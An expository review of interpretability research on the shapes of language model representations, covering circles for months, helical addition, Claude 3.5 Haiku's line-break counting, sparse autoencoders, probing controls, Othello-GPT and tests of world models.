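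Topology in language models appears to depend on the network's design. Fitz and colleagues devised a measure of topological complexity called perforation and used it to compare GPT-type transformers with gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary. The recurrent networks had a more complex topology. This topology changed in a pattern that was common to natural languages but absent from artificially generated data, which suggests that something in the statistics of real text produces it.

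Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks because they work better at scale, yet their activation vectors had the simpler topology in this comparison, so greater topological complexity doesn't necessarily indicate greater ability. The result also doesn't fit the idea that all networks that learn the same language arrive at the same shape.

### Separability during reasoning

Chun and colleagues studied how manifold capacity changes while a model writes out its reasoning. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate 256 logical expressions, each with 31 operations. A much shorter example is "(True and False) or (True xor True)", which evaluates to False ("xor" is true only when exactly one side is true). The model had to work through the operations one at a time in a fixed format. It got 99.2% of the final answers right, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

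The fixed format allowed Chun and colleagues to compare activation vectors at the same stage of different problems. For each operation, they grouped the vectors by whether the correct result was True or False and calculated the capacity. In layer 20, the capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and fell soon afterwards. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation used the result. Probes could still decode the result after the capacity had fallen, so the vectors still contained the information, but the two groups were less well separated.

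The pattern also appeared when the model had to decide from a prose paragraph whether a person met a set of conditions, such as a minimum age or income. It appeared in two other models on the logical expressions, although one, gpt-oss-20b, gave the right final answer only 78% of the time.

Chun and colleagues interpret this as a way to keep the number of dimensions small, since the model separates only the results needed at the current step. Both the TwoNN estimate and the participation ratio stayed near 10 throughout the reasoning. This figure describes vectors from one narrow kind of problem, taken at matching points in a template, so it doesn't estimate the dimension of the model's whole representation space.

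They also regard the pulses as evidence that the model reasons as it writes, rather than imitating the form of reasoning. The pulse just before an answer is weaker evidence, because any model about to write "True" or "False" correctly must distinguish the two cases by its last layer, whatever method it used to decide. The start of the rise is more informative because it came earlier, when the model wrote down the inputs to the operation and the result became computable.

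The fall afterwards may occur because attention can retrieve the result once it is in the text, so it doesn't need to stay well separated at later positions. This would use the representation space efficiently, but it needn't involve a separate process to manage that space.

### Tests of the manifold hypothesis

None of these measurements shows that a language model's vectors form a smooth manifold. TwoNN gives a dimension estimate for any set of distinct points, even one made of pieces with different dimensions. If half the points lie on a curve and half on a surface, the estimate falls between 1 and 2, so it is wrong for both pieces.

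Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested the hypothesis more directly in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025). They examined the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. On a smooth shape, the number of points within a distance r of a given point should grow regularly as r increases. Their test also allows for some shapes that aren't ordinary manifolds, such as a thickened sheet, which has an extra dimension at short distances. In several open models, they still found many tokens whose surroundings were too irregular to pass.

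The result is strong evidence that the vectors for a model's whole vocabulary do not lie on a single smooth manifold. This isn't very surprising, since a vocabulary mixes ordinary words with punctuation, word fragments and pieces of computer code. Parts of the vocabulary could still form orderly shapes, such as a loop of the twelve months. The result also doesn't show what happens in later layers, where a token's vector depends on the text before it.

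### The dispute over "applied topology"

*Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) led to a long discussion that May on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The essay was based on Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, and Olah replied that he had tried hard to understand networks through topology and had found it useful in places. But after a decade, he wrote, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it."

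He had made more progress with linear features (concepts encoded as directions in representation space) and circuits (networks of connected features). He added that linear features don't necessarily conflict with the manifold hypothesis. His reply is an experienced researcher's judgement about which tools have been productive, and it doesn't contradict the theorems about what layers can do to topology.

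Other commenters objected to the word "topology". The essay said a translation model learns a topology in which "bread" is close to the Spanish "pan", but closeness of this kind depends on distance, which is a geometric property. One critic remarked that it would be foolish to ignore size, as topology does, when telling a tabby cat from a tiger. The essay's author conceded that he had used "topology" loosely and should have written "surface".

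He also had a reasonable defence, though it applies only to distances in the input and not to those the network creates. A picture of a stop sign may be close in pixel values to a picture of a red drinks can, so distances in the input can be a poor guide to what the pictures show, and a network has to rearrange such data drastically.

The critics are right about the output of a language model, because topology alone can't determine its predictions. If we double every entry of the final activation vector, the topology of the cloud stays the same, but every token's score doubles. This has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the most likely token becomes even more likely. Topology is more useful for showing what some networks can't do however they stretch the data, as with the linked rings.

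Rieck defended both geometry and topology in 2026, in response to Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on specialised knowledge. Rieck complains that reviewers use this lesson to reject mathematical ideas that don't yet work at a large scale. By that standard, he argues, reviewers would also have rejected convolutional networks, the image-processing design that Yann LeCun described in 1989. These networks became dominant only after 2012, when graphics processors made it practical to train them.

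Rieck distinguishes tools that observe a model from tools that change how it processes data, and he admits that not all geometric and topological methods are efficient yet. The history of convolutional networks is a reason to be patient with slow methods, but it doesn't show which of them will eventually succeed. His main example from language models, intrinsic dimension, is based on distances, so it supports geometry more than the topological approach that Olah found unproductive.

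The philosopher Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, raises a difficulty for the alternative that Olah prefers: as networks grow more complex, they become harder to explain purely by taking them apart. A description of the overall shape could then be useful even if it doesn't identify the components that produce it, much as a map of traffic jams is useful without recording each driver's decisions.

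## Directions, circles and curves inside language models

Most descriptions of the inside of a language model are built from linear features, which are concepts encoded as directions. Olah found these features more productive than topology. How far an activation vector extends along a direction gives the concept's strength. If a model had a direction for cooking, the activation vectors for a recipe would extend far along it, while those for a tax form would hardly extend along it at all. A later layer could measure the feature with a single dot product.

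The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to everything a language model represents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) describes the hypothesis as historically claiming that every concept lies along a line, and that an activation vector is a sum of a few of these one-dimensional features from a very large set. Considerable evidence supports single directions. Researchers have found them for the truth of a statement, a place's longitude and positions on an Othello board.

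### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition.

Suppose three features share a plane and are represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU changes the negative ones to 0, so the reading is exact. If two features are active with strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on features rarely being active together. It works much better in high dimensions, because random directions are closer to perpendicular. In a 4,000-dimensional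 space, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once.

### Circles for days and months

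A single direction can't represent a cycle such as the months of the year. If January is at 1 on a line and December is at 12, the two months are as far apart as possible, even though January follows December. A circle places them next to each other but needs two dimensions.

Engels and colleagues defined a concept as needing several dimensions if it can't be split into features that vary independently or into features that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude are two separate features if they vary independently. Breeds of dog might take many directions, but a text that mentions one breed activates only one of them. A circle can't be split in either way, because its horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to at most two values, and at most points neither coordinate is zero.

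To search for such features, they grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around its own circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral.

They then gave models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B, from Meta, answered 143 of 144 correctly, and Mistral answered 125. GPT-2 answered only 10, so a model can have a circle of months without being able to calculate with it.

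In Mistral and Llama, however, the circle affected the answer. In an intervention, a deliberate change to activation vectors, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. For points off the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. These interventions are good evidence that the models get the starting day or month from the circle, but they don't show how the models do the addition.

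### Addition by rotation

Months can be added by rotating around a circle. If each month is placed at 30 degrees times its number, January is at 30 degrees and November is at 330. Adding five months means rotating by 150 degrees. Starting from November, this gives 330 + 150 = 480 degrees, which is the same angle as 120 degrees, the position of April.

A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use the addition formulas:

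cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

November has the coordinates (0.87, −0.5), and a turn of five months has (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 for the cosine and 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 for the sine, which is the point at 120 degrees. To choose a month, the network can take the dot product of this point with each month's position. April scores 1, March and May score 0.87, and October, on the opposite side, scores −1.

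A fixed matrix could do the rotation if the number of months were always five. When the prompt supplies the number, the network has to multiply coordinates from one input by coordinates from another, which a fixed matrix can't do. Attention can do this because it multiplies queries by keys. The feedforward stages in Llama models can too, because they multiply two sets of intermediate values.

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in 2023 in small transformers trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm, "pizza", that uses the same kind of circles differently, so the shape alone doesn't determine the computation.

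Large language models appear to represent numbers using both a straight line and circles when they add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes these representations as points on a helix. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, while others go around circles. For example, 6, 16 and 26 share a position on a circle with period 10, so that position gives the last digit.

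At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum modelled the activation vectors at the last token better than the 27 main directions of variation did. In the model examined in detail, feedforward stages in layers 14 to 18 built this helix. Later feedforward stages and a few attention heads then turned it into scores for the possible answers.

This is fairly good evidence that the answer depends on a helix for the sum. The evidence that the model computes that helix by rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that two other models also use the "clock" algorithm because those models have a helix for the sum, but a different method of adding could produce the same helix. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes their work for not demonstrating how a model implements the geometry or uses it in computation.

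### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B solves calendar problems by adding numbers, not by rotating around the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Researchers found a small set of dimensions that held the result of the addition and copied the values in them from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February, about as reliably as it answered such questions without the copying. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying in this direction gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. On a circle of twelve months, 2 and 14 are the same point, so a result stored there could not have led the model to answer 14.

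The timing is also evidence against rotation. The result was present at the last token by layer 18, but the circle for the answer month appeared there only in layers 22 to 25.

Llama does add with circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For five months after November, four of these circles would hold the following positions:

| Period | November (11) | Five months (5) | Sum (16) |
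| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 11 | 5 | 16 |

Only 28 of the units in layer 18's feedforward stage, about 0.2%, perform most of this computation. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other units in that stage to zero reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

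This account also explains some errors. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied result still gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the number to the right month. How it makes that conversion is still unknown. The circles may also not fully explain the addition, since steering the answer with them required enlarging them tenfold.

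The result is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions on the months circle, because that circle can supply the starting month even if the addition happens elsewhere. However, the result covers only one model and only questions that add a number of hours, days or months.

### Counting characters on a curve

The most complete account of a language model computing with a curve is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published in October 2025. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width.

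In the main example, the width is 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42 characters and leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break. If the element were tin, the word would fit. A table of short word sequences can't reliably distinguish these cases, because "also called" may end at character 42 of one line and character 20 of another. The model also receives tokens without their lengths and has to infer the width from earlier lines.

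The model first has to count the characters since the last line break, which it does with several attention heads (the parallel comparisons within an attention stage) in the first two layers. Roughly, each head estimates how many tokens have followed the break, multiplies by an average length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve.

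Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisted curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a single direction, still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A successful linear probe is therefore not evidence that the model stores a quantity on a straight line.

The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to leave a readable gap between neighbouring counts. Separate dimensions would use up 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbours apart while all the vectors stay similar in length. To fit in those few dimensions, the curve has to ripple, so that as the difference between two counts grows, their vectors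 become less similar, then slightly more similar again. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the circle of months also ripples, in a third dimension.

The second step compares the count with the line width. Each line-break token holds the width of the line it ends, using a separate curve. The query and key matrices of certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, twist the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The twist raises the cosine between matching points on the curves from at most about 0.25 to close to 1.

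A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a count of i is at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k is at 2k degrees. If the head turns every count by 10 degrees, the dot product is

cos(2i + 10 − 2k)

which is largest when k − i = 5, whatever the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when about five characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising without a peak at the right place.

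One head isn't precise enough, since it gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, for example. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output places each number of remaining characters at its own point on a two-dimensional curve.

In the last step, layers near the end of the model represent the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular dimensions. When the model adds these representations, all the combinations form a grid, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from the words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

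Gurnee and colleagues tested the account with interventions. Removing the dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the count in the aluminium example with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The researchers also used the account to find a way to mislead the model. The string "@@" appears in records of changes to code, where the count may need to restart, and some counting heads attend to it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that were very disruptive were also typical of code. This supports the account more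 strongly than a well-fitting curve does, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict where the model would fail.

Some parts of the process remain unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token.

### Moving along a curve

If a model stores a quantity on a curve, moving the activation vector along the curve should change the quantity. The usual method, steering, adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation vector in a straight line. Goodfire compared the two methods in its network that predicts images of the simulated car in a valley. Moving the vector along the fitted curve produced images of the car moving smoothly over the hills. When the researchers moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled, and sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve and the car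 jumped to the position stored there.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that geometry gives better control. The car is also an unusually favourable case because only one visible thing varies.

Results in language models are more mixed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, another Goodfire study, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B between the average positions for values such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly.

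*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), a paper from outside Goodfire, fitted a curve to activation vectors for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Moving vectors along this curve influenced the release years that Llama 2-7b gave.

In a Goodfire experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues steered a language model along the circle of weekdays and saw its output change smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined this experiment in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found that the smoothness depends on steering close to the output. When they steered in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and then changed rapidly between one day and the next. Smooth changes in the output therefore don't prove that the points between two weekdays represent anything in the model.

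Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might belong in the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a given day shifts its position towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after, which suggested that the model represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

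Steering halfway to the next day on the weekday circle changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day, but not on that circle.

Sentences expressing uncertainty about the day didn't produce vectors in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved along one day's radius towards the centre instead of around the circle. In excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text mostly shifted all seven days together and left them in separate clusters.

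This is good evidence that the weekday circle joins seven separate states. It is weaker evidence about other curves, because a text can't mention a day between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the shape itself in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also from Goodfire. Llama-3.1-8B initially got 36.3% of questions about months with sums up to 96 right. They trained it to place the starting month and the number to add more exactly on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers. On line breaks, the same approach reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

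The neater circles seem to explain only part of the improvement in arithmetic accuracy. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the shape had therefore changed something else that mattered, and it is not clear what.

### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

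A sparse autoencoder usually needs many separate directions to describe a curve. Three directions 120 degrees apart can produce any point in a plane as a sum with no negative coefficients, but most points need two directions at once. With twelve directions, one for each month, every month needs only one. Training penalises the use of several directions at once, so it favours the set of twelve over the set of three.

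Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two clean ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. A small group of directions can span the whole curve and be active everywhere along it, or each direction can cover its own stretch. In tests on artificial data with known curves, the first outcome was most common when the autoencoder used about four directions at a time. They found that in practice sparse autoencoders tend to produce a mixture, in which many redundant directions overlap and the curve is hard to see in any of them.

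Goodfire describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" near one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. A sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 directions. The automatic labels for these directions cover topics such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolution and the sides of triangles, but no label is about rhyme.

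If a concept lies on a curve, steering with a single direction may push the vector off the curve, which could explain why such steering often works badly. It could also explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model find different directions, since many different sets of directions can cover the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for directions that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and grouping them to recover the curve. This worked well on artificial data.

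Directions are still useful for finding curves. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaks with only probes and interventions, and made no progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then found the curve through ten features from a related tool, each active over a range of character counts. They regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say that the features alone make the computation look needlessly complicated.

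### Whether curves contradict linear features

Modell argues that curved manifolds are compatible with both the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. The circle of months lies in a plane, and a dot product gives either coordinate of a month. Several circles and curves can occupy different dimensions and be added together, just as single directions can.

The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Bhalla and colleagues see a sharper conflict, because the hypothesis doesn't cover the meaning of distances between points on a curve. But their formal model includes the hypothesis as a special case, in which every manifold is a straight ray from the origin. The evidence from circles therefore counts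 against the claim that each concept has one direction, but not against the claim that activation vectors are sums of simpler parts.

Nobody has a good estimate of how common curved features are. Bhalla and colleagues call them ubiquitous, but they chose concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, and wrote prompts that varied little else. Their results show that such concepts can form curves, but not what share of all a model's concepts do. Most examples from other studies are also cycles or ordered quantities, where researchers already knew what shape to expect.

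Engels and colleagues searched less selectively. They went through 1,000 groups of features without choosing the concepts in advance, and found few that anyone could interpret. They suggest that most such features may have more than two dimensions, that the grouping method may be too weak, that researchers may have failed to recognise some of them, or that there may not be many.

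## When an internal shape counts as a representation

A tree's rings record its age, but nothing in the tree depends on counting them. A curve in a network's representation space could likewise be informative to researchers and make no difference to the output. Calling it a representation requires evidence that it plays a part in what the network does. Four tests, roughly in order of difficulty, provide such evidence:

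1. Readout: a probe can predict the quantity from the activation vectors.
2. Intervention: changing the vectors changes the output as the quantity predicts.
3. Generality: the same internal state serves several tasks and works in new cases.
4. Error: the state can be wrong, and the output then errs accordingly.

An ordinary thermostat can pass all of these tests. Its sensor reading follows the room temperature, and if someone warms the sensor by hand, the heating switches off. The same reading can also control a fan, and it works in weather the manufacturer never tried. The reading can also be wrong, as when sunlight warms the sensor and the heating stays off although the room is cold. Passing the tests therefore doesn't amount to understanding or supply the communicative intent that Bender and Koller require.

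The error test matters because a state that could never be wrong wouldn't be about anything in particular. Suppose a state occurs whenever a horse is present, and also when a cow stands in poor light. We could say it represents horses and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents "a horse, or a cow in poor light" and is always right. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these descriptions the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which raises the problem for neural networks, argues that we have to look at how a state functions in the whole system. If a language model in this state then predicts words about saddles, "horse" is the better description.

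### Why a probe proves little

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may compute a quantity instead of finding it in the network's activations. Because different prompts almost always give different activation vectors, a powerful enough probe could in principle work out anything that follows from the prompt, whether or not the network had done so.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe has memorised its labels. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task assigns each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "table" might always be a verb and "run" a preposition. The network can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. If a probe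 scores 97% on the real labels and 93% on the random ones, its high score is weak evidence about the network. If it scores only 70% on the random ones, its high score is stronger evidence that the network's vectors encode parts of speech.

Control tasks can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Simple word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, also contain a circle of months, but they have no later layers that could use it.

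### Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs far from the last move.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. They did not give it the rules, the board or information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began on square C5, one of the four possible openings. Its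 error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the network's best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. The untrained network's vectors also contain information about the moves, so if the probes were working out the board by themselves, they should have done well there too. The comparison is not a complete control, since the untrained network may hold that information in a form that is harder to use.

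Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network didn't store the board in a simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the problem was labelling discs by colour. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). If "mine" lies at one end of a direction and "yours" at the other, black discs switch ends after every move, so no single flat boundary separates black from white. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with the "mine" and "yours" labels, compared with 75% with colour labels. Always choosing the most common colour for each square and turn was 61.8% accurate.

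Both groups also tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the activation vectors until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

| Change to the board | Average errors with the change | Average errors without it |
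| --- | --- | --- |
| One disc changes colour (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| One disc changes colour, by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| One disc disappears, by adding a vector | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The unreachable boards are especially good evidence, because the network can't have memorised what follows them. Nanda and colleagues' result is good evidence too, because their method only adds the probe's own directions to the vectors.

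However, a network doesn't always use the information that a probe can read from it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe can read the board even in a one-layer version of the network, but that shallow versions don't use it for their predictions. The original network doesn't rely on the board alone either. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the network's internal board in these positions still changed the moves as predicted, so the network probably combines several methods.

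The interventions also provide a test of error, though a limited one because the researchers caused the errors. After a change to the network's internal board, its moves fit the altered board instead of the real game. A stricter test would check whether the network's own illegal moves would be legal on the board decoded by the probe. Such cases are scarce, with one illegal move in 10,000 predictions. The line-position curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku provides better evidence of this kind, because ordinary text ("@@") was enough to cause an error.

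### A board built from local rules

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as an example of a network that has learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. The evidence is stronger for the board than for the rules. A person would update the board after each move, but a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't make those updates one after another.

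OthelloGPT seems to use many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites one that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular unit shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the player who has just moved. This can be wrong, because the unit responds only to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not to the colour of the discs. Other parts of the network then have to correct the error.

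To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each unit's output. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, a tree with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced rule-like units with the fitted trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those units.

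They also switched off units that respond to a particular pattern of discs. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of a move that was legal because of that pattern fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases. The tenfold difference supports the proposed rules. But in most cases the probability did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must also help predict these moves.

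Many of the local rules in Othello-GPT take the state of some squares as input and update the state of others, so they are a way of computing the board. This makes it misleading to treat them as the alternative to a world model, as large sets of local rules sometimes are. They are still evidence against the idea that the network has learned the short general rule a person would state, which is the same for every square and direction.

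### Larger models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters each. Trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 3% to 6%.

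Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead. They looked for the linear map that brought one model's activation vectors closest to another's. Even when they didn't specify which vectors belonged to the same position in a game, the aligned vectors had average cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.97. In examples from two models, the square whose vector was closest to the predicted move's vector was also next to that move on the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider their results considerably stronger evidence that the models learned the board than the earlier experiments.

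This seems too generous, since two models may agree because both have computed the board state or because both have stored the list of moves they received. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games, so their similarity can hardly come from an accurate representation of the board. The study extends the finding about legal moves to larger models and other designs, but it includes no interventions, and its evidence for readout is indirect.

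### Good directions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how misleading good predictions can be. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that has no information about the board and always gives every column the same probability still suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

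Vafa and colleagues look at longer continuations. Their compression score measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same position. Their distinction score measures whether the continuations it allows differ in the right ways after two sequences that lead to different positions.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from random walks through the streets, and a third from slightly altered shortest routes. The third did about as well as the first. The researchers also tested the models with detours, replacing some of a model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

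| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of differences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes when detours replace 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes when detours replace 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

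The model trained on shortest routes passes the readout test but fails badly on generality, partly because shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers above other streets. They then added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model made them. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so scattered mistakes can't explain the strange map. However, the same model coped well with detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always lead to bad directions.

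The original network that Li and colleagues trained on random Othello games did well on the same kinds of test, and continued to play almost perfectly legal games after detours. The version trained on tournament games failed almost immediately, although the usual tests had shown little difference between the two networks. Language models available in 2024 also gave correct answers despite having incoherent states. For example, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle involving three people but had a compression score of only 0.21.

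### Orbits without the law of gravity

A harder test of generality is to give a trained network a new task that depends on the same facts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a transformer trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is

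F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to describe the predictions, and it found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

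The strange formulas may not be stored in the network. The search returns the formula that best fits the predictions, even if they are inaccurate, so the results show only that the predictions followed no single simple law. The comparison may also be uneven, because the comparison model received the masses, whereas the transformer received only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the orbit when the star is much heavier. The missing information could explain part of the failure, but it doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance.

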